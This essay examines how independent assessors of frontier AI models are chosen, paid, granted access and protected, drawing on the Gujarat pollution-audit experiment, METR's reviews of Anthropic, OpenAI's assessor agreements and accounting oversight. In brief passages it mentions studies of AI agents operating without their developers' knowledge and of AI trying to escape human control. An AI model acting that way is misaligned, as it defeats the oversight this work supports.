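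But developers share some interests, such as avoiding a finding that every model's safeguards are inadequate. They can all threaten to leave the fund if payment is voluntary, or steer it towards easy questions if they sit on its board. The United States dealt with this in accounting by making public companies pay a compulsory fee to the body that oversees their auditors. An AI fund would need a similar fee, with no seats for developers on the body that picks the assessors.

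Insurers could also pay the assessors. In the 1890s, fire insurers in Chicago backed the electrical testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, because faulty wiring cost them money. An insurer that covered a developer's losses would have good reason to want a truthful assessment, and could charge the developer more if the result was bad.

Assessment funded by insurers works less well for the disasters that worry frontier assessors most. If a policy pays at most $500 million and an accident causes $50 billion of damage, the insurer bears only 1% of the cost. Its assessors would sensibly concentrate on common accidents that the policy would fully cover. The developer could also choose the insurer with the least demanding tests.

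### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay assessors comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where factories with a high potential to pollute needed an environmental audit each year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and reported the results to the state regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They randomly selected 233 factories for new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

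1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, so the factory couldn't choose a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
3. Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. These repeats, known as back-checks, showed whether the first reading was believable.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were more accurate.

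Auditors under the old rules hid a lot of pollution. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), but the back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement came from changing auditors' incentives, not only from removing dishonest ones.

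The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The heaviest polluters made most of the cuts. That makes sense because the regulator tended to save its harshest penalties for extreme violations, which truthful reports made easier to find.

### What AI could copy

All four parts have an equivalent in AI, although some would be much harder to set up than others.

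| Part of the experiment | Equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A neutral body draws from a list of qualified assessors | The list is short, and developers would lose their say over who comes |
| Central payment | A levy or public money pays a fixed fee | Someone has to make developers contribute |
| Back-checks | A second team repeats some tests on the same model | No instrument gives the true level of danger |
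| Pay for accuracy | A bonus for results that hold up | Both teams may miss the same ability |

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy, and it's the part Anthropic says it wants. But Duflo and colleagues tested the parts as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed to the 80%. Central payment may have mattered most, or auditors may have told the truth mainly because someone might repeat their measurements. A pooled fund might achieve very little if it let each developer choose its own assessor and never checked the work.

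Random assignment addresses assessors' hope of being invited back more directly than a pooled fund does. If a draw decides who assesses a developer next year, a friendly report this year doesn't improve an assessor's chances of being selected. The draw would have to account for skills and conflicts of interest, so that a biology group isn't sent to examine a company's computer security, for example. If a task had perhaps three suitable assessors, the developer could guess who was coming but still couldn't choose among them.

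Even if assessors were assigned at random, they might still hope for a job at the developer they assess or need its models for other research. These incentives matter more in AI, which has about five leading developers, than in Gujarat, which has hundreds of factories.

The biggest difference is that the law required Gujarat's factories to have an audit and they couldn't refuse the auditor the researchers sent, while frontier developers can mostly refuse an assessor. Unless a law makes developers accept the assessor chosen at random, even one with generous independent funding may get no access to the systems they are meant to assess.

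### Access on the developer's terms

METR has been unusually frank about what it gives up to get access. In February and March 2026, it examined how likely AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were to operate without their developers' knowledge. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, describes the terms of its access.

The developers gave METR access to their models and a wide range of non-public information. They had no right to approve the public report, and METR calls this a meaningful improvement on some earlier agreements. The developers saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

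Any developer could leave the exercise silently, for any reason, until it had approved non-public information for the report. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company withdrew because it disliked what METR found. If companies with bad results were more likely to leave, the report would make the industry look safer than it was.

METR also let developers remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. It pushed back only when a deletion seemed important enough, and admits that its need for strong working relationships made it less willing to do so. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies.

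Leaving out a weak claim is often good practice, but METR might have kept some of these claims if it had not needed the companies' goodwill, and outsiders cannot tell how many. METR stands by its conclusions and says that future assessments should have clearer standards for what assessors and the public get to see. It seems unfair to criticise METR for these admissions when assessors that admit nothing may have accepted worse terms.

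Developers can also limit an assessment by giving assessors too little time. SecureBio agreed to spend five business days testing OpenAI's Astra model for biological risks before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of the work and then got only four days, NPR reports. AEF-1 says that at least 20 days are often necessary.

At that pace, the invented team's 12 members would have a total of 48 working days instead of 240. Its three elicitation engineers would have 12 of those days instead of 60, and could easily spend half of them getting the model to run properly. The biologists would have almost no time to write new questions after seeing the first results. SecureBio responded by testing less, and disclosed the shortfall. A team that does this should say clearly which risks it didn't examine.

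### When the public can't see the evidence

Deeper access also exposes more secrets that the developer will want to delete from the assessor's report. METR's November report on Anthropic drew on training data, computing figures, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times.

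Anthropic had the right to censor non-public information. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the deletions included an analysis of what might slow progress down. As a result, the public has to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

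Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". He accepted that "we redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reason was that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying.

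That is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but it also suits Anthropic, and an assessor can't test it by publishing the details to see what happens. A better solution is to show the full evidence to another reviewer that is independent of the developer and can keep secrets, such as a government institute or a second assessor. That reviewer would have the final say on whether a deletion protects the public or only the company.

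Heavy redaction also makes the assessor's funding more important, because readers who can't check the evidence or repeat the experiments must rely mostly on the assessor's skill and independence.

### What OpenAI allows

Assessors learn a lot from a developer's employees. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "tell you what you're missing." Employees will only do this if they think it is safe.

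OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in autumn 2026 may have made that harder to believe. OpenAI says the employees broke its rules on sensitive information, but two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, attribute the dismissals to how they communicated with outside evaluators. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties.

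OpenAI disputed that account. It said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety work.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule by giving information to an assessor. Colleagues can become more cautious without knowing the truth. An engineer with a mortgage who has found a worrying result may keep quiet, and an assessor will never know that she had something to report.

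OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors, announced a few weeks later, give employees a formal way to talk to them but control it closely. Under Apollo Research's agreement, OpenAI approves a list of employees the assessors may speak to. If anyone else contacts the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to people not on the list.

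According to Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. It is fair to protect OpenAI from a false rumour in an official-looking report, but the rule also lets the company withhold confirmation of something true. If that happens, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

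Von Arx also complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's Slack, the internal chat system where an employee would normally see what colleagues argue about when no outsiders are present. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, says the company is giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Transluce says OpenAI has to approve Transluce's staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It is reasonable to check people who will see unreleased models, but if the company under assessment also judges conflicts of interest, it can reject a former employee with a grudge and approve one who hopes to return. A neutral body should judge the conflicts, and OpenAI should have to give written reasons for any security objection.

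Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its public report can't include results about such models, even if the worst behaviour appears there. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access. That committee is closer to OpenAI than an outside regulator would be, but it might still act on a finding that the company's executives would prefer to ignore.

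OpenAI's agreement with METR lets METR set its own priorities, but mainly within one large training run. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reported that OpenAI acknowledged the work would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, so its work may make the models safer without the public learning much about them.

These terms are stricter than those for the six METR employees embedded at Anthropic. METR has the same donors in both cases, but its freedom differs because each company wrote its own rules.

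Transluce can keep asking OpenAI for more access, and it will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Every assessor should insist on publishing a list like this, because it makes the rules on access visible. A developer that refused the same request from three assessors would face pressure to explain why, though the list wouldn't force it to grant access.

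## Organising the assessment to offset ties and gaps in knowledge

When some members of a team have ties to the developer and others barely know how it works, a lead assessor with 20 days can partly offset both problems by mixing people whose weaknesses differ and limiting what each of them decides. A list of refused requests shows readers what the assessors didn't see, but it doesn't help the lead with either problem.

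### Mixing insiders and outsiders

Suppose five people each score how dangerous a model is, and the team reports the average. Some are insiders who have worked for the developer. They understand the model well, but their scores are all biased in the same direction. The outsiders' scores are unbiased but vary more.

Each person's error is a bias *b* plus a random error that averages zero and has standard deviation *s*. The panel's error is therefore the average bias plus the average random error. Squaring that and averaging over many assessments gives

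expected squared error = (average bias)² + (sum of everyone's *s*²) ÷ *n*²

where *n* is the number of people. The other terms vanish because the random errors are independent and average zero. If everyone has the same *b* and *s*, the formula becomes *b*² + *s*²/*n*, which is the shared bias squared plus the variance divided by the panel size. Adding people shrinks the second term but does nothing to the first.

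In this invented case, insiders have a bias of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1, while outsiders have a bias of 0 and a standard deviation of 2:

| Insiders | Outsiders | From bias | From random error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

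One insider would be much more accurate than one outsider (an error of 1.64 against 4), but five insiders do slightly worse than five outsiders because they share a bias that averaging doesn't remove. A panel of two insiders and three outsiders does best.

Nobody has measured these numbers for AI assessors, and different values would change which panel is best. If the insiders' bias were only 0.2, five insiders would be the best panel, with an error of 0.24. If it were 2, they would be by far the worst, with an error of 4.20, and five outsiders would be the best. A panel of two insiders and three outsiders would have an error of 0.57 in the first case and 1.20 in the second, so it would not be the worst in either case. That makes it a fairly safe choice for a lead assessor who can't tell how biased the insiders are.

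The calculation also assumes everyone's score counts equally. In a real meeting, the person who built half of the developer's testing software will do most of the talking. Someone who knows the team will average the scores can also exaggerate their own, since raising one score by five points raises the average of five scores by one. Using the median instead makes the result much harder to shift this way.

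The assumption that errors are independent is more likely to fail. If the three outsiders know only what the two insiders tell them, they may adopt the insiders' average. The panel then has the same error as two insiders alone, 0.64 + 1/2 = 1.14, although readers would still see three members without ties. That error is worse than any row in the table.

Assessors can easily end up reading another review of the work they are assessing. When METR (2025) reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models, it received a draft of Anthropic's internal review of the same report. Anthropic then published both reviews. The draft was probably useful, and METR disclosed having received it, but agreement between two reviewers means less if one has read the other's draft. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic,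 Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report they were reviewing, and called their review "relatively lightweight".

Deeper access fills the gaps in evaluators' knowledge but may strengthen their ties to the developer. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. That is a good aim, but outsiders will close the gap mostly by learning from Anthropic.

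The lead assessor can protect some independence with very little extra work. Everyone should write down a score and their reasons before the first discussion. The outsiders should run a few tests of their own before reading the developer's risk report, and insiders should pass on original documents instead of their own summaries.

### An untied lead and narrow roles for specialists

The lead assessor chooses the tests and writes the conclusions, so they should have no ties to the developer. Specialists with ties can then do narrow tasks that depend mostly on their knowledge and as little as possible on their judgement.

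On the hypothetical team of 12, the engineer who used to work for a developer can find the training records, explain what they mean and suggest where to look for problems. She shouldn't decide which tests to drop, when elicitation has gone far enough, or how serious a result is. If she says a strange gap in the records is harmless, she should write down why, and one of the elicitation engineers should try to prove her wrong.

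This division of roles offsets bias, but a lead who has never worked inside a developer may know too little to notice that an explanation is nonsense. The best protection is a second specialist with ties to a different company, or an academic who can at least ask for the underlying data.

It also does nothing about the lead's employer, which may depend on the developer for access. A lead who starts without ties can also acquire them. US rules require the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years. Bak-Coleman notes that embedded assessment borrows from the use of resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and the US nuclear regulator moves those inspectors to another site after seven years at most. Neither limit would matter to a six-week pilot, but AI companies change so quickly that a permanent team of embedded assessors should probably rotate its lead every year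 or two.

### Fixing the methods in advance

A biased assessor can make a model look safer by choosing the tests after seeing some results. A plan written before testing makes this harder. It should list which tests will be run, which tools and how many attempts the model gets, what counts as success, and when elicitation stops. Stopping after three days of changes that haven't raised the score is a much better rule than letting the engineers stop when they are satisfied.

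Evidence from medicine suggests that committing to a plan in advance matters. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials funded by the US heart institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found that the treatment worked. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome before starting, only two found that it worked. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but it's unlikely that treatments suddenly became so much worse.

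AI assessors need more freedom to change course than researchers running a heart trial, because they often discover a few days in that the model can do something nobody planned to test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge. The team can do this and still work from a plan if it dates and explains every change and keeps the original. The lead could give a copy of the original plan to a university or another assessor on the first day.

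The developer should know the scope of the plan but not the test questions, since it could train the model on them. But according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), assessors who test a model through its owner's servers hand over their questions in readable form, and owners almost never give them a copy of the model. AVERI, the institute that Miles Brundage runs, tried to solve this problem with Google's Gemini. It used hardware that can confirm which program it is running, so that Google couldn't see the questions and AVERI couldn't copy the model. However, AVERI still has to trust Google for part of this setup.

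Fixing the methods in advance doesn't help a team that doesn't know how to test a model, because the team will carry out a bad plan as written. Someone outside the team with experience in elicitation should therefore read the plan before the work starts.

### Written dissent and signed findings

A report that gives only a single agreed conclusion doesn't show how many of the assessors believe it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team about how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Disagreement is normal when the evidence is ambiguous. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence METR couldn't publish had several plausible interpretations.

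Anyone on the team should be able to add a signed dissent of a page or two, which the lead can answer but not edit. The physicist Richard Feynman got one into the 1986 report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, after threatening to take his name off it. His dissent is probably now the best-remembered part of the report. In it, he wrote that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

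Dissent helps most when the dissenter knows something the majority doesn't, or has no stake in pleasing the developer. It won't help if the whole team shares a bias. It may not offset ties to the developer either, because a junior assessor who hopes for a job there has a reason to keep quiet. The lead can make dissent less awkward by privately asking each member which conclusion they trust least.

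Feynman's threat worked because the commission wanted his name on its report. Signing findings also gives assessors a reason to take care, since an assessor who signs the biology section risks her reputation if it turns out to be careless. Each section should name the people responsible for it, unless naming someone would put them in danger.

Evidence from accounting is mixed on whether naming the person responsible improves the work. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li found that audits got better, and more expensive, after Britain required the partner in charge to sign them. When the United States made firms name the partner, Lauren Cunningham and colleagues found little evidence that quality changed. Signing an assessment takes so little effort that it is worth requiring anyway, though it can make people timid. An assessor who wants to work for the developer may be less willing to sign a harsh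 finding than to let it appear under the organisation's name.

### A second team

Even honest experts reach different answers from the same evidence. In one experiment, 29 teams of researchers received the same data on football matches and were asked whether referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. A reader who saw only one team's answer could not have known how much it depended on that team's choices.

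Two teams that assess the same model separately can expose this kind of variation. They need equal access, because otherwise nobody can tell whether they disagree about the evidence or saw different evidence. They also need to keep their results from each other until both have finished.

Current programmes don't work like this. Reuters reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Assessors in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. Those in the third also get access similar to an employee's. METR is in the third tier and SecureBio is in the first, so if they disagreed about a risk, Anthropic could stop SecureBio from publishing its view but not METR. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio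 more access and freedom after the current review. OpenAI's four assessors mostly examine different things, so together they cover more topics but do little to check one another's findings.

A second team offsets bias best when its ties differ from the first team's. It also offsets gaps in knowledge, because the two teams may miss different things. But if both depend on the developer for access, both have the same reason to soften their criticism.

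The main objection to using a second team is that assessors are scarce. A developer or a government could easily afford the extra salaries, but the six teams in the earlier hypothetical calculation would make only three pairs. Duplicating the statistics and the governance review every time would be wasteful. A lead assessor could instead duplicate only the test where a mistake would be most dangerous, such as the one for help with making a virus.

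### Back-checks

Back-checks like those in the Gujarat experiment need far fewer people than a second team. For AI, a back-checker would pick tests at random after the first team has submitted its results. Suppose the team ran 40 tests and got four of them badly wrong. If the back-checker repeats eight tests and always recognises a bad one, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (32 × 31 × 30 × 29) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 61%

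Repeating 16 tests raises it to about 88%. Even 61% should make an assessor think twice about stopping early to please a developer.

AI tests are hard to repeat because the developer may have updated the model in the meantime, and the same model can answer the same question differently. For a second team to repeat a test, the first team has to keep full logs and the developer has to keep the tested version available. Government institutes are still working out how to make tests comparable. UK AISI says the issues that need attention include the settings under which a model generates its answers and the criteria for scoring them.

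A back-checker who follows the first team's method exactly will repeat its mistakes. If both give the model the same poor tools, both will conclude that it can't hack a bank. It's better for the back-checker to repeat half of the sample exactly, which catches carelessness and dishonesty, and redesign the other half, which may catch ignorance.

### Letting the developer correct facts

A developer should see a draft because assessors make mistakes about complicated systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors, while preventing undue influence on the conclusions. In practice, corrections can be hard to distinguish from undue influence. A developer who points out that a filter covers four languages, not three, is correcting an error, but one who asks to replace "the filter blocked most attacks" with "the filter is robust" is trying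 to change the findings.

The developer should send its corrections in writing, with evidence, and the lead should decide which to accept. The developer should have to list separately any redactions it makes to protect secrets, so that it can't remove an embarrassing sentence by calling it confidential.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports under several versions of this process. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, or to redact any part of it. They report that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made only minor changes after its feedback, mostly to wording, and changed none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about one review, but a veto can influence reviewers even if it is never used, because they know about it while they are writing.

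METR (2026) offers a better precedent. Anthropic revised a report on Claude Opus 4.6 while METR was reviewing it. METR published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. Readers could see what Anthropic had changed and whether the revisions had changed METR's conclusions.

METR did the same in May 2026 with a more critical review. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

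Part of Anthropic's case was a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It argued that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it could do all of that research alone.

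METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Anthropic was expected to revise the public report, but in its updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

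This is good evidence that an assessor with many ties to a developer can criticise the developer in public. The miscounted answer is the kind of error an outsider finds by reading the original data. Still, an assessor risks less by telling a company that it reached the right answer badly than by telling it that its model is dangerous.

METR went further in November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The disagreement was partly about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic publicly reported a speedup, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central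 estimate just below two and considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Anthropic's wording was accurate, so a process limited to correcting facts would not have changed it. The change required an assessor who had read both versions and was free to say that the public one was misleading.

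### Publishing ties and methods

Readers can't weigh an assessment without knowing who did it and how. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues proposed "audit cards" for this purpose, a standard set of facts to publish with every assessment. They cover six subjects:

1. who the assessors are, including their expertise and background
2. what they evaluated, and what would make the result out of date
3. how they did it
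4. what access, time, computing and money they had
5. how the assessors were chosen and paid
6. who reviewed the work, and how readers can report errors

On each subject, the card should also give the reasons for the assessors' choices, their assumptions, and the limits of the result.

Staufer and colleagues scored the 20 reports in their study, dated 2023 to 2025, on how much they disclosed about each subject, using a scale of 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive information). The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators tested and 1.15 on how, but only 0.35 on access and 0.15 on how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Just three reports gave any information about choice and payment, all from developers writing about their own models. None of the reports from METR, Apollo Research or the British institute did. The scores don't measure the quality of the testing. Practice has also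 improved since, and METR's recent disclosures about its staff and its terms of access would score much better.

AEF-1's checklist covers some of the same topics, but it has other gaps besides its narrow question about employment. Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard can't deal with a developer's power over future access, and that it allows an assessor's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Publishing an audit card with the checklist would partly address the problem with donors, because the card has a space for funding sources, but neither document can address the developer's power over access.

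There is no agreed format yet for assessment reports. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) wants evaluators to explain why they designed a test and which contexts the results apply to. UK AISI reports that it is still an open question how flexible templates for outside assessors should be. A fixed template makes reports easier to compare, but it may not suit both a biology trial and a review of a company's committees, which have little in common. A short card in a fixed format, with a free-form report attached, seems good enough.

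Every report should also state how much it relies on the developer's own claims. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The first, which they consider the best of current practice, relies heavily on information from the developer. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the developer only at the fourth level, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at that level.

Publishing methods also lets other people find mistakes that the team didn't know enough to notice. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If she's right, a respected assessor's word deserves less trust than it would in accounting, and the evidence itself needs to be public. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of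 American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators should share their results so that other evaluators can judge their quality.

This can conflict with safety, since a detailed method for eliciting dangerous biological information from a model is also useful to people who want to cause harm. METR's November assessment partly solves this with a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check the withheld evidence, but they can see which conclusions depend on it.

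### The letter of September 2026

The AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on 18 September 2026 in which assessors and academics tried to turn many of these arrangements into common terms. The letter later gathered more than 200 signatures, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on AI, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

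Besides the limits on commercial ties, the letter asks that assessors have full editorial control and that several assessing organisations work inside each developer, free to publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees. The AI Evaluator Forum also wants assessors to be able to communicate directly with a developer's board, talk privately with employees, and have the same access as senior staff who do similar work.

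The letter would allow redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. These exceptions allow more than they seem to, since Anthropic's reasons for redacting METR's November report would fit at least two of them. The time limit is more useful, because a detail that is a valuable secret today may be common knowledge in a year.

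Many of the signatories run assessment organisations and would benefit if developers had to admit more assessors. That is a reason to have someone other than assessors enforce the letter's conditions, though it doesn't make the conditions wrong, since most are standard in other fields. The letter says that its conditions should be standardised, codified and enforced, and that embedded assessment should not replace wider public transparency.

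### Accreditation and an auditor of auditors

Accreditation means that a recognised body checks an assessor's competence and rules before the assessor can use a title or do certain work. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with several tiers and special endorsements. This would suit a field where a good biology group may know nothing about computer security. Its main benefit is to screen out incompetent assessors, as long as the exam tests elicitation and not just paperwork.

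Accreditation does little to make assessors independent of developers. American regulators officially recognised the main credit rating agencies decades before 2008, yet the agencies gave top grades to mortgage securities that collapsed. Bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted, and Siegel-Singh worries that AI audits could repeat the agencies' mistakes for the same reason. A strict entry requirement could make matters worse by leaving developers with only three or four accredited assessors, all of whom they know well.

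Somebody also has to check assessors after they start work. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the files, and judge whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion.

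The PCAOB, which oversees audits of US public companies, reported serious deficiencies in 34% of the audits it inspected in 2021, 40% in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These figures can't show whether inspections improve audits, because inspectors deliberately choose many risky audits and a rise might mean that they have become stricter.

Better evidence comes from foreign companies listed in the United States, because some countries refused to let the PCAOB inspect their auditors. In 2016, Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weak financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The countries differ in other ways, but the comparison is sensible. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett later found that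 investors responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after the inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.

Inspections also drove firms out of the market. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox counted more than 600 small auditors that left after the 2002 law, and found that they had been worse than those that stayed. Accounting still had enough auditors without them, but AI assessment has only a few dozen organisations, so similar inspections might drive out the incompetent ones and leave nobody to do the work.

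The PCAOB has many critics. POGO, the watchdog group that also studied the FDA's panels, calculated in 2019 that the board had found 808 defective audits by the four biggest firms but fined them only $6.5 million, when it could have sought more than $1.6 billion. Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman argued that companies can learn little from the board's public reports about which auditor is better, partly because the law keeps criticism of a firm's internal quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year.

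KPMG, one of the Big Four accounting firms, hired former staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board's inspectors planned to examine. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle the resulting case with the Securities and Exchange Commission. An AI oversight body would need cooling-off rules for its inspectors, and should select assessments for inspection randomly and at the last minute.

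On balance, the evidence supports copying the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), but with larger penalties and more informative reports. An AI version would offset carelessness and some bias among assessors. It could reduce their dependence on developers only if it also had power over developers, for example to punish a developer that dismissed an assessor for an unwelcome finding. It would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as everyone else, so it might begin with a dozen people who recheck a few assessments a year.

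Politics could delay or undo it. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished even the PCAOB and moved its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, though the final law left that out.

### Legal protection

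Assessors and the employees who talk to them need protection from the developer if they are to report bad news. A developer might sue an assessor for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and even if the assessor would win, a small nonprofit could spend a year's budget on lawyers before a judge looked at the case. The September letter calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

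Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbours", laws or promises that protect assessors who act in good faith and follow established good practice. They also want to avoid a gap in which nobody is liable for harm. Total immunity would be a mistake, because fear of lawsuits also makes assessors careful. A reasonable law would protect assessors whose honest findings turn out to be wrong, but not those who report tests they never ran.

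Employees have more to lose. OpenAI's dismissal of three people, two of whom attribute it to their contact with outside evaluators, showed a gap in the law. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, forbids frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act. It does not cover reports to private assessors, so an employee who gave the same information to METR would need some other legal protection and might be breaking a confidentiality agreement.

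Legislators could fix this by adding accredited assessors to the list, as long as the assessment is official and the assessor has agreed to protect secrets. That would give accreditation another purpose, because a court would need to know who counts as an assessor. The law should also cover engineers outside the safety team, who may be the first to see a problem.

Until then, the contract between the developer and the assessor can give employees some protection. Reuters reports that METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. The contract could state that nothing an employee says in such an interview is grounds for discipline, unless it is a deliberate leak to somebody else. The assessor could also interview 20 people chosen at random, as well as anyone it particularly wants to see. A worried engineer could then speak without standing out, since 19 colleagues would have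 been interviewed the same week.

These protections reduce dependence more directly than anything else a lead assessor can arrange. They also offset ignorance, because employees know where the problems are. They have no effect on an assessor who is biased in the developer's favour, and they can't make a developer invite an assessor back. Where access is voluntary, a company that dislikes a report can let the contract run out instead of suing.
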